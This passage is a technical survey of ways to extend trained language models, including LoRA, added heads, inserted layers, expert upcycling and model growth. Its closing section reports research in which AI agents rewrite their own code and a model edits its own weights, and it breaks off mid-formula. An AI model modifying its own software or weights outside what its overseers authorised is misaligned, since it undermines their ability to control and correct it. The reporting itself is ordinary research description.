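Developers who want a trained model to learn new material rarely add attention heads. They more often add corrections to the existing matrices, widen the feed-forward layers, insert whole layers, or add alternative feed-forward layers that the model switches between. Like a new head whose output rows start at zero, most of these additions can leave the model's output unchanged at first and train while the old weights stay frozen. The methods differ in where the new weights enter the computation, which affects what those weights can learn, how much they slow the model, and whether a developer can remove them later.

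### LoRA: corrections inside the existing heads

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual standard of comparison. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze a weight matrix W₀ and added the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank r of 32, A compresses the input x to 32 numbers, B expands them back to 2,048, and the constant α scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so B learns first, just as a new head's output rows learn before its other weights.

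Hu and colleagues corrected only attention matrices. Let P_i be head i's table of attention weights, and let M_i be the product of its value matrix and its output block. The layer's output is then

$$\text{with LoRA: }\sum_{i=1}^{h}P_i'XM_i'\qquad\text{with an added head: }\sum_{i=1}^{h}P_iXM_i+P_{h+1}XM_{h+1}$$

where the primes mark whatever the correction has changed. LoRA can change what every head attends to and what it copies, but the sum still has h terms. A new head adds a term with its own attention pattern.

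Suppose two texts each have two tokens, and each token contains one relevant number. The numbers are 2 and -1 in the first text, and -1 and 2 in the second. The layer should write two results to the residual stream: an average with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and a plain average. The targets are (1.4, 0.5) for the first text and (-0.4, 0.5) for the second. A single head computes one average and multiplies it by a fixed row (p, q), so the ratio of the second result to the first is the same for every text. The target ratios are 0.36 and -1.25, so no correction to that head can produce both. Adding a second head that attends equally to both tokens solves the problem.

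LoRA could also solve it by adapting another existing head to compute the plain average, much as the small correction in Jin and colleagues' experiment made frozen heads perform a new function. A new head is therefore necessary only if no existing head can be adapted without the model losing something it needs.

The formula also allows a fair comparison of the sizes of LoRA and an added head. In a layer with four square matrices of width 2,048, LoRA of rank r adds 4 × r × (2,048 + 2,048) weights, and a head of dimension d adds 4 × 2,048 × d. These are equal when r is half of d, so LoRA of rank 32 and one head of dimension 64 each add 524,288 weights. In Meta's small model, the key and value matrices are narrower because query heads share them, which raises the matching rank to about 39.

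LoRA takes less computation to run than a new head with the same number of weights. After training, the developer can add LoRA's correction to W₀, which leaves the model with its original shape and speed, and can subtract it again to switch tasks. A new head can't be merged this way, because one softmax generally can't reproduce two separate sets of attention weights. However, a server that has merged one task's correction can't easily process requests for another task in the same batch.

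On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory saving comes from not storing optimiser averages for frozen weights, so adding a few heads to a frozen model would save about as much memory.

### Other additions to attention

The method most similar to adding heads is probably the tiny-attention adapter. Zhao, Tan and Mei (*Tiny-Attention Adapter*, 2022) inserted attention heads of dimension 1 into RoBERTa-large, a text-understanding model with 355 million weights, and trained only those heads and the output layer for each task. With one new head per layer, the adapters amounted to 0.05% of the model's weights. On the GLUE language tests, they beat full fine-tuning and every other small addition except one that combines many adapters.

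The new heads worked about equally well after the old attention step or in parallel with it, which is where an ordinary added head would go. Heads of dimension 4 did slightly worse on the two tasks Zhao and colleagues tried. Training four heads and averaging their weights into one slightly improved results on the same tasks. Averaging would normally ruin heads that do different jobs, so these four had probably learned much the same thing. The experiments show that very small new heads can adapt a model to classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not test text generation or measure forgetting.

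Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter*, added no heads. They gave the frozen heads in the upper layers a few learned vectors to read alongside the text, with attention weights of

$$\big[\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{softmax}(S_{\mathrm{learned}}),\;\;\mathrm{softmax}(S_{\mathrm{text}})\big]$$

Here S is the scores, and g is a gate for each head that starts at zero. The separate softmax preserves the old behaviour. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a learned vector with a score of 2 to the same softmax would give it 40% of the attention and reduce the tokens' weights to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. With separate softmaxes, the tokens keep their weights, and the learned vector contributes only as g moves away from zero.

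Training 1.2 million weights this way taught a 7-billion-weight Llama model to follow instructions in one hour on eight A100 processors, compared with 1.5 hours for LoRA and three for full fine-tuning. *On Zero-Initialized Attention* (Diep, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later gave a statistical theory of how well training can estimate the vectors and gates. The learned vectors are the same for every text. They can steer how the model responds, but they don't add a new way to move information from one word to another.

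New heads have a much clearer purpose when the model needs a new source of information. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected a frozen language model to images, which its existing heads could not process. They inserted layers whose queries come from the text and whose keys and values come from the image, again with a gate that starts at zero. In the 3-billion-weight version, the overall score on five image and video tests was 70.7. It fell to 66.5 without the gate, and to 62.7 when they trained the language model instead of freezing it. Inserting the new layers after every fourth old layer, instead of every one, lowered the score by only 1.9 points and reduced the time per training step from 1.74 to 1.02 seconds.

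### Wider feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so adding units to them lets the model compute more about each token but not gather more information from other tokens.

Adila and colleagues doubled the width of Gemma3-1B's feed-forward layers by copying every unit and halving the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. They then compared two training methods. G-Freeze trains only the new copies, while G-Train trains all the incoming weights and freezes all the outgoing ones. The new tasks were English-French translation, entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), science questions, and mathematics problems. G-Freeze generally matched or beat full fine-tuning on these tasks, but G-Train did better than G-Freeze on mathematics.

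G-Train's advantage may not come from enlarging the network at all. Each copy starts with the same incoming weights as its original, and both have the same frozen outgoing weights. Without dropout or other noise, they therefore stay identical during training, as copied heads do. The enlarged layer then computes only what the original layer could have computed with its incoming weights trained. G-Freeze avoids this problem because it trains the copies and keeps the originals fixed.

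Growing nine or ten layers worked about as well as growing all of them, and it cut the trained weights from about 60% of the original model's total to about 30%. To choose the layers, Adila and colleagues first ran ordinary fine-tuning and picked those whose weights changed most, and this extra run offsets some of the saving. Growing more layers helped most on mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning had made complex changes in nearly every layer.

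The evidence on forgetting comes largely from WinoGrande, the pronoun test. With G-Freeze, accuracy stayed within two points however many layers grew. With G-Train on mathematics, accuracy declined gradually as more layers grew, as one might expect when the old weights are also training. Ordinary fine-tuning on entailment or translation reduced it to nearly zero. A model could lose factual knowledge or another language without doing worse on this test.

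The function-vector heads provide some independent support. For entailment, five of the ten most important heads stayed the same after G-Freeze, compared with two after ordinary fine-tuning. The summed output of the important heads had a similarity to the original of 0.95 after G-Freeze and 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, G-Freeze kept five heads and ordinary fine-tuning kept three, with similarities of 0.76 and 0.58 respectively. The summed output can evidently stay much the same even when half of the leading heads change.

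### Inserted layers

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) inserts whole layers, each with its own attention heads and feed-forward part. Every new layer copies the weights of the layer below it, except that both of its output matrices start at zero. This applies the method for adding heads to a whole layer. *LLaMA Pro* enlarged Llama 2 7B from 32 to 40 layers and trained only the new layers, using 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The model's score rose from 13.1 to 28.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 46.9 to 47.9 on MMLU.

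A smaller experiment on legal text compared several methods. The general score in the table averages five tests, and the legal score comes from a test on unfair contract terms.

| Method | General | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | not reported |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| Expert layers | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| 1 inserted layer | 56.0 | 67.5 |
| 8 inserted layers | 56.7 | 75.1 |
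| 32 inserted layers | 56.5 | 73.9 |

LoRA forgot least and learned least. At this rank it had about as many trainable weights as the eight inserted layers, so the number of new weights doesn't explain the difference. The inserted layers also caused some forgetting, and with eight of them the MMLU score fell by about five points.

*ADEPT* (2025) tested inserted layers on medical material and found little systematic benefit from inserting more than four. The exception was LLaMA3-8B, which did best with 16, possibly because its pre-training had prepared it less well for the new material.

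Other experiments have given conflicting results on how well inserted layers protect old abilities. In SCALE's Korean test, LLaMA Pro forgot less English than LoRA, the reverse of the legal result. Lok's inserted layers badly damaged predictions on old text, and Adila and colleagues found severe forgetting when they added zero-initialised layers to frozen Gemma models. The choice of new text may explain part of the conflict. LLaMA Pro's mathematics data included scientific papers and web pages, which would have refreshed some of the model's general English.

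### Expert layers and routers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Its output is

$$y=\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

where the router sets p_i to zero for every expert it doesn't choose. The model can store much more without using all of it on every token.

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) added mixture-of-experts layers to an ordinary trained model by copying each chosen feed-forward layer into 32 experts and adding a randomly initialized router. They left the attention heads unchanged. After about 50% more training, their upcycled T5 language models beat the originals by 1.5 to 2 points on a set of language tests. A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the original model's training compute to catch up with an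 upcycled one.

If the router's weights add up to one, identical experts preserve the output, since 0.7 × FFN(x) + 0.3 × FFN(x) = FFN(x). Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that making the weights add up to one helped image models but hurt language models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes current software that nonetheless supports output-preserving upcycling.

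Copied experts pose the same dilemma as copied heads. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which presents a family of open multilingual models, resets some of each expert's weights so that the experts diverge. *SPRI* (2026) warns that such random changes can disrupt what the model has learned, especially when little further training follows.

#### A test with medicine and law

The most useful recent comparison is *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2026), which adapts Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B to medicine and law with 393,000 examples per subject. Its method, DS-Upcycling, keeps the original feed-forward layer as a general expert and adds one copy for each subject. DS-Upcycling first trains the router to recognise the subjects from 256 examples of each, then trains only the matching expert and the router on each subject's data. LoRAMoE instead uses a router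 to weight several LoRA corrections. The table gives average test scores.

| Method | Llama: medicine | Llama: law | Llama: general | Qwen: medicine | Qwen: law | Qwen: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.2 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.7 | 53.9 | 51.6 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| LoRA | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| LoRAMoE | 66.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
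| LLaMA Pro | 65.3 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| Copied experts, all weights trained | 51.0 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| DS-Upcycling | 68.4 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 |

DS-Upcycling has the best average in every column. Copied experts without DS-Upcycling's safeguards did about as badly on Llama as full fine-tuning, even though they left the model's output unchanged at first.

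Cao and colleagues report that after training, their router chose the right subject expert for 90 to 98% of inputs, compared with 43 to 70% for the other upcycling methods. A choice counted as right if the correct expert was among those selected, so with two of three experts active, random choice would score 67%. The weaker routers were therefore at or below chance.

Keeping unrelated weights frozen mattered more than the router's special training for medicine and general ability, but less for law. Without the router's special training, Llama's scores fell by 1.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in law and 1.0 on general tests. When every subject expert trained on every subject, they fell by 6.1, 1.0 and 4.5 points respectively. The experiment covers only two subjects. Each expert is also a full copy of a feed-forward layer, so some of the advantage over LoRA may come from the experts' size.

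#### Joining separately trained modules

Experts can also come from separate training runs. In Branch-Train-MiX, developers train several copies of a model on different data, turn their feed-forward layers into experts and average their attention weights. According to *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), which shares its main title with Komatsuzaki and colleagues' earlier paper, this method is more efficient than plain copying, but the advantage shrinks with longer training. Averaging could also blur a head that has taken on a new role in only one copy. Keeping each copy's heads separate would avoid that but would multiply the size of the key-value cache.

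### Several additions in one model

Suppose a developer trains one module for law and later another for medicine. If the model adds their outputs together, the medical module also affects answers to legal questions, even if the legal module's weights are frozen.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured this interference with LoRA on sequences of 15 tasks. They gave each correction a gate between 0 and 1 and designed the gate for a new task to stay near zero on old ones. To do this, the method keeps the new gate's weights perpendicular to the directions of the old tasks' internal vectors. It stores only these directions and none of the old text.

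If the old vectors all point along (1, 0), for example, the new gate might have weights of (0, 3). An old vector then gives a dot product of 0, and the gate function |2 × sigmoid(b) - 1| is also 0, so the gate stays closed. A new vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives a dot product of 2.4, which opens the gate to 0.83. If the new vector also pointed along (1, 0), the gate would stay closed, so the method depends on the tasks producing vectors that point in different directions.

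On Llama-2-7B, adding the gates to an existing LoRA method raised the average final score from 39.4 to 51.1 and reduced average forgetting from 15.8 points to 5.0. Without the constraints on the gates, forgetting was 23.5 points, more than with no gates. Liang and Li caution that the constraints accumulate and may eventually hinder new learning.

Added heads would interfere in the same way, because their outputs also add up in the residual stream. A gate of this kind could control a head as easily as it controls a LoRA correction, and could turn the head off on texts where its output isn't useful.

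If the old weights stayed frozen, a developer can delete a LoRA correction or an inserted layer as cleanly as an added head. The same is true of the copied units in G-Freeze, provided the developer also doubles the outgoing weights that were halved. A module that trained while an earlier one was active may depend on the earlier module's output, so removing the earlier module can damage the later one.

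### Costs, and which material suits which method

The table applies these methods to one layer of Meta's small model, with two bytes per cached number.

| Addition | New weights | Extra cache per token | Can merge into old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, on all attention matrices | 425,984 | none | yes |
| One head with its own keys and values | 524,288 | 256 bytes | no |
| Ten learned vectors, as in LLaMA-Adapter | about 20,500 | none | no |
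| Doubled feed-forward layer | 50.3 million | none | no |
| One inserted layer | 60.8 million | 2 KiB | no |
| One additional expert | 50.3 million | none | no |

An expert thus has as many weights as 96 complete heads. It takes up memory even when the router doesn't select it, and total memory use grows with every subject added.

Speed also depends on whether the hardware must finish one part before starting the next. Hu and colleagues found that small feed-forward adapters, which run after the existing parts of each layer, slowed GPT-2 medium by 21 to 30% on single short requests but by only 2 to 3% on batches of 32 longer ones. A new head can run alongside the old heads, so it should cause less delay than an inserted layer with the same number of weights.

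LoRA is the sensible first choice for a new format, a style of response or a skill close to one the model already has, and the evidence for it is broad. Wider feed-forward layers and inserted layers provide more capacity for learning from a large body of specialised text. The evidence for them is moderate, since results on forgetting conflict and the experiments often use few tests. Experts suit several distinct subjects, provided the router can separate those subjects and the server has enough memory. The results in medicine and law are strong for two models, but they don't show what happens with 20 subjects.

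Added heads have the weakest direct evidence. In one of the few tests, reported in an appendix to *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila and colleagues increased either the number of heads or their dimension. Both worked worse than widening the feed-forward layers, and growing attention as well as the feed-forward layers brought no further improvement. Size may explain part of the gap, because doubling this model's feed-forward layers adds about 60% to its weights, while doubling its heads would add less than 10%. The tasks may matter too, because translation and question answering use connections between words that a trained model already makes well. Added heads are more likely to help with material that requires new connections. The strongest example is Flamingo, where the old heads had no access to the images.

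## When enlarging a trained model is worth the computation

A developer can train a model of the larger size from the start instead of enlarging a small one. Enlarging is worthwhile only if it reaches the same quality with less computation, and whether it does often depends on whether the total includes the computation used to train the small model.

Adding a few heads takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch. One new head in every layer of Meta's small model raises the computation for each further training token by roughly 1%. Training the enlarged model on 60 billion tokens, the amount of Korean text in the SCALE experiment, would take less than a hundredth of the computation Meta used to train the original on up to 9 trillion. The realistic alternative to adding these 16 heads is therefore to continue training the original model without them. Training from scratch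 becomes a serious option when the model at least doubles in size, and nearly all published measurements concern growth on that scale.

### What counts as a saving

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. If a small model trains on D₁ tokens and the enlarged one on D₂ more, the total is

$$C\approx 6\,(N_{\mathrm{small}}D_1+N_{\mathrm{large}}D_2)$$

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Yu and colleagues apply this to their mixture-of-experts model, which they widened after 100 billion of its 200 billion tokens. When they doubled the residual stream, the weights in use went from 450 to 900 million. Training at the larger size throughout takes 10.8 × 10²⁰ operations and the grown model takes 8.1 × 10²⁰, a saving of 25%. If the small model's training counts as free, the same run saves 50%.

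| What doubled | Saving, small model counted | Loss: from scratch / grown | Average of 12 tests: from scratch / grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner width of the experts | 20% | 2.3096 / 2.3153 | 59.64 / 60.30 |
| Residual stream | 25% | 2.2795 / 2.2933 | 60.46 / 61.13 |
| Both | 35% | 2.2225 / 2.2415 | 60.89 / 62.55 |

The percentages follow from the schedule alone. The experiment tests whether the grown models keep their quality, and they mostly do. They predict text slightly worse and score slightly better on the tests, but much of that advantage comes from a single arithmetic test. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 points, so it is safer to call the models about equal. Training was also faster in practice, taking 140 hours instead of 209 with both widths doubled.

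Yu and colleagues also gave both approaches the same total computation, counting the small model's training, and the grown models reached a lower loss in all three settings. This is the fairest comparison, and it applies to a lab that plans the enlargement in advance and has kept the optimiser's running averages.

### The savings reported before 2025

Growth can save time because a small model takes more training steps per hour. But the small model learns less from each step as training goes on, so at some point a larger model improves faster per hour. Yao and colleagues used short trial runs to choose what to enlarge and when. They added most of the layers last because extra layers slowed training a lot and helped little early on. Deep models made faster early progress with slightly fewer heads, so their BERT-Large kept 12 heads per layer for the first 600,000 of 900,000 steps before going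 to 16.

With every stage counted, training time fell from about 71 hours to 32 for BERT-Large and from 26 to 15 for BERT-Base, with equal or better test scores. GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current language models do, gained less. Its time fell from 53 hours to 38, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Yu and colleagues got similar speed-ups of 1.27 to 1.49 times, and Kapl and colleagues got a similar saving of about a quarter by repeating middle layers, so the larger BERT gains are probably a poor guide to current models.

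LiGO, short for learned linear growth operator, replaces copying with a trained mixture of old weights. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, build each matrix of the larger model as

$$W_l^{\mathrm{new}}=\sum_j w_{lj}\,B_jW_jA_j^{\top}$$

The matrices A and B widen each old layer's matrix by adding rows and columns that are weighted sums of the old ones. The numbers w then blend the widened layers into new layers. One entry of a new head's query might be 0.6 times an entry from the first head plus 0.4 times one from the fifth, so a new head can combine several old heads instead of duplicating one, as ordinary copying does. LiGO trains only A, B and w for 100 steps. Normal training of the larger model then starts from the resulting weights.

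LiGO saved 44.7% of the computation for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium. When only the width grew, as happens when a developer adds heads and widens the residual stream, it saved 41.6% on BERT. These figures include the 100 steps but leave out the computation used to train the small model. BERT-Small has roughly a fifth as many weights in its layers as BERT-Base. If both trained on the same amount of text, counting BERT-Small's training would cut the 44.7% saving about in half. The smaller GPT-2 has about a third as many weights as GPT2-Medium, so under the same assumption, training it would have taken more computation than LiGO saved.

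Both ways of counting are valid. Someone who downloads a trained model spends no computation on training it. A lab that trains a small model only to enlarge it spends the full amount, and a lab that would have released the small model anyway is somewhere in between. But leaving out the starting model's training makes a growth method look better when it starts from a larger model. LiGO saved 30.3% of the computation for training BERT-Large when it started from BERT-Small and 45.2% when it started from BERT-Base, which took much more computation to train.

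### Stacking layers

Stacking is cruder than either method. It repeats a small model's whole stack of layers, so layers 1 to 6 are followed by layers 1 to 6 again. This changes the model's output but works well. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) grew a 6-layer model into one with 24 layers and 1.1 billion weights. Growing it in one step gave an average accuracy 2.4 points higher than doubling it twice with training in between.

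*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (Süalp and Rezaei, 2025) summarizes a comparison at 7 billion weights, in which a stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a standard model reached with 300 billion. Including the small model's initial training lowers this 35% saving by less than a percentage point, because the small model had a quarter of the layers and trained on only 10 billion tokens. That took about as much computation as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens.

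In the same comparison, widening gave no benefit, probably in part because it was done by plain copying. When Yu and colleagues doubled the residual stream this way, their model's test average was 59.25, below that of the model trained from scratch.

Stacking also has the clearest documented use in a large released model. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked it to 28 layers as the starting point for the 560-billion-weight LongCat-Flash. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) supports the choice with tests on models that use 6 billion weights per token. An earlier example of growth is FLM-101B, an open model from 2023 whose developers used methods derived from those of Yao and colleagues. Still, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* describes growth as largely absent from production training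 despite years of research.

#### Does a stacked model forget less?

Süalp and Rezaei fine-tuned the stacked and the standard 7-billion-weight models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, on three tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying to emotional situations and writing questions. They did not mix in any old data. After each task they measured the percentage drop from the original test scores, then averaged the three drops.

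Reading comprehension scores fell by an average of 6.8% in the stacked model and 11.9% in the standard one, and reasoning scores by 7.3% and 8.2%. Both models' scores on knowledge questions rose, but they were between 24% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The standard model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 63% to 56%, while the stacked model's stayed near 61%. The only sizeable benefit of stacking was in reading comprehension, measured with one test on one pair of models. This is weak evidence that stacking protects against forgetting. It is even weaker evidence that adding heads would, because the model was enlarged before most of its pre-training, and fine-tuning later changed all the weights.

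### How much growth, and for how long

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* looks for the point at which enlarging a trained model is no longer worth the computation. It uses models with between 14 million and 1.2 billion weights, and widens them by adding whole heads of a fixed size and enlarging the residual stream and feed-forward layers. The preferred method multiplies all the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise everywhere. This severely degrades the model's output at first, but the model recovers within a few steps and ends up better than one enlarged by copying.

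Growing a trained model beats training from scratch only up to a certain growth factor (the new size divided by the old). For a model of 287 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, that limit was about 4.6 when the small model's training was not counted. When it was counted, no growth factor gave an advantage. Three quarters of the way through the same budget, the limits had been 5.3 without the small model's training and 4.0 with it. This sudden drop may partly reflect the fitted curves and the lowering of the learning rate at the end of training, but longer training clearly favours starting from scratch. The recommendation is to double the model at most, and to prefer growth when the enlarged model will train on no more than about 20 tokens per weight.

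For a doubled version of Meta's small model, that would be about 50 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Meta used for the original. Growth therefore works best at token counts far below those developers now use to train small models.

### Why a well-trained model gains less

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the small model's own training affects what comes later. In more than 450 runs, they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on D₁ tokens of web text. They then either trained the same network on code or mathematics, or doubled the model and continued on web text, for D₂ tokens. For models of one size, the final loss followed

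$$L=A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\ln D_1}+E$$

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, through α₁, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, through α₃, so each additional token helps less. Without the α₃ term, the formula's error on stacked models was nearly three times as large.

Their fit for stacking across model sizes, which adds a separate term for size, gives α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003. For a small model trained on 10 billion tokens, the natural logarithm of D₁ is 23.0, so the strength of the second stage is

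$$0.119-0.003\times 23.0=0.050$$

Ten times as much second-stage text then multiplies the part of the loss that depends on training text by 10 to the power -0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. For a small model trained on a trillion tokens, the logarithm is 27.6 and the strength is 0.036, so the same increase in text reduces that part of the loss by only 8%. These percentages are rough because the published α₃ has one significant figure, but the first reduction is larger for any positive α₃.

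In runs that grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights, the starting model with the most training always gave the lowest loss, but its advantage shrank as second-stage training continued. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, a starting model trained on 74 billion tokens gave a loss 0.008 lower than one trained on 9 billion. After 258 billion, the difference was 0.004. The formula implies that the order eventually reverses, but Liew and Kato found no clear reversal even in very long runs, where noise was as large as the differences.

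They found that training from scratch eventually overtakes growing a smaller model, even when the computation used to train the small model isn't counted. For a model of 100 billion weights that doubles by stacking, they estimated that this happens at 13 trillion tokens in each stage. That estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. The published coefficients give about 12 trillion, and changing α₃ from 0.003 to 0.0031 lowers the result to less than one trillion. The largest starting model in the experiments was also a hundred times smaller than the one in this estimate.

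The cause is unsettled. Models that had trained longer showed larger gradients in the second stage, and Liew and Kato suggest that small changes to these models' weights affect the loss sharply. Other possible signs, such as the size of the weights, showed no clear pattern.

The law applies to continued training as well as growth, since the same form fits models trained further on code or mathematics without being enlarged. In the fits across model sizes, α₃ is 0.003 for stacking and 0.001 for continued training on code, so the effect seems stronger for growth. Heavily trained models had the least spare capacity for new material in Marek and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to enlarge them, but according to the law they will also improve slowly afterwards.

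### Choosing between the three

A developer with a finished model and a modest amount of new text should first train the same network, either with LoRA or with some old text mixed in. Of the ways to test whether the model lacks capacity, this takes the least computation. If performance on the new text stops improving while old abilities start to decline, a reasonable next step is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition, whether heads, feed-forward units or a few layers. These options all take little computation, so the choice should depend on what the addition learns and what it damages.

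Doubling the model makes sense when the developer needs a larger model, already has the small one, and has enough computation for only a short run. For a lab planning a large model from the start, stacking after a brief first stage is the better-tested option, and a disappointing result wastes very little computation because the small model needs so little. Training from scratch is better when the computation budget allows very long training at the final size, or when the small model is less than about a quarter of that size.

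Short trials can help in choosing how to enlarge a model. Among the signals that needed little computation in Unlu's small experiments, the most reliable overall was how far the enlarged model's predictions moved from the original's during the first few training steps. Most growth studies don't compare the enlarged model with the original trained further using the same computation, which is the comparison that matters most to the owner of a finished model. Yu and colleagues come close to making it. Their small model reached a loss of 2.367 after 200 billion tokens, and the version with a doubled residual stream reached 2.293 with 50% more computation. A fair test would have given the small model that additional 50% too.

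## What a model would need in order to extend its own architecture

A language model that can write and run code could in principle do all the work of adding heads to a copy of its own weights. People use the term "self-modifying" AI for at least five different things, most of which leave the network's architecture unchanged, so a model described this way doesn't necessarily extend its own architecture.

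### Five kinds of self-modification

Some networks change part of their own weights while they process a text. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which a slowly trained network writes the "fast weights" of another as it runs. For each input, the slow network produces a key k and a value v, and the fast matrix changes by

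$$W\leftarrow W+v\,k^{\top}$$

Suppose the fast weight matrix W starts at zero and stores the value v = (3, 2) under the key k = (1, 0). A later query of (1, 0) then retrieves (3, 2), and a query of (0, 1) retrieves nothing. This retrieval is attention without the softmax. In a 1993 extension, a network learned to modify its own fast weights, with errors or rewards among its inputs. Later versions learned their own rules for continual learning. Fast weights therefore work as a memory and as a learned learning rule, but W stays the size its designers chose.

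An agent, meaning a language model together with the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory, can rewrite that software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Every version that could still edit code went into an archive, from which later rounds drew their starting points. Over about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent's new features included viewing files by line and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model. The improvement was therefore in the software, and the model's weights never changed.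 The procedure for choosing which agents to modify was also fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the agent rewrite the part that generates its modifications.

A model can also write its own fine-tuning data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. Ordinary software fine-tunes the model on these statements with LoRA, then tests whether it can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL then trains the model on the statements that led to the best answers, so that it learns to write better ones. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, and adding statements the model wrote before SEAL training gave 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, accuracy was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from statements written by the much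 larger GPT-4.1.

SEAL also taught Llama-3.2-1B to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20%. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could learn. Repeated updates gradually erased what earlier ones had taught. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. SEAL's self-edits contain only data and settings for a fixed training procedure, so the model can't give itself a new attention head.

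Agents can also edit the training code of another model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites autoresearch, in which an agent changes a training script while the evaluation stays fixed. Agents that do architecture research usually work this way, because the script can define the network as well as its training. The agent itself improves only if the newly trained model replaces the one inside it.

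If the model in the training script is a copy of the agent's own, and the agent enlarges it, this is self-extension, in which a model adds parts to its own network. No published experiment appears to include all of this, but two from November 2026 each covered about half.

### An agent that writes heads, and a model that edits itself

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gave the weights of small open models to a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to write new abilities into the models. The agent added attention heads and feed-forward units to existing layers and calculated their weights without gradient training. It could run the small model at most 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time.

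In one session, the agent taught Qwen2.5-1.5B exact multiplication by adding 100 heads and 6,252 feed-forward units to the first 12 of its 28 layers. The agent could test the model only on numbers of up to six digits. On longer numbers, up to 20 digits, the enlarged models still averaged 100.0% accuracy, whereas LoRA with the same practice budget reached 2.1% at most. Nearly every group of new parts had a gate that stayed at exactly zero unless the prompt had the expected form. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, the gated additions for six reasoning tasks didn't change the model's predictions. Ordinary added heads write to the residual stream on every text, so gating is an advantage for narrow tasks.

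These abilities are very specific, and some of them weakened when the wording of the question changed. For multiplication, the agent also had a manual that described a working design. It had no such design for two logic tasks (following directions and evaluating true-or-false expressions). In Qwen, seven of the ten sessions on these tasks produced additions, which averaged 100.0%, and the other three ran out of time. The agent can evidently design new heads as well as copy an existing design, but it was a frontier model working on a much smaller one.

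Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had Qwen3.5-27B edit itself. The model could read and replace its weight matrices in Python, inspect its internal vectors and test its edits on practice problems, but it couldn't use gradients. One of the tools weakened whatever a matrix writes in a chosen direction u:

$$W\leftarrow W-\alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

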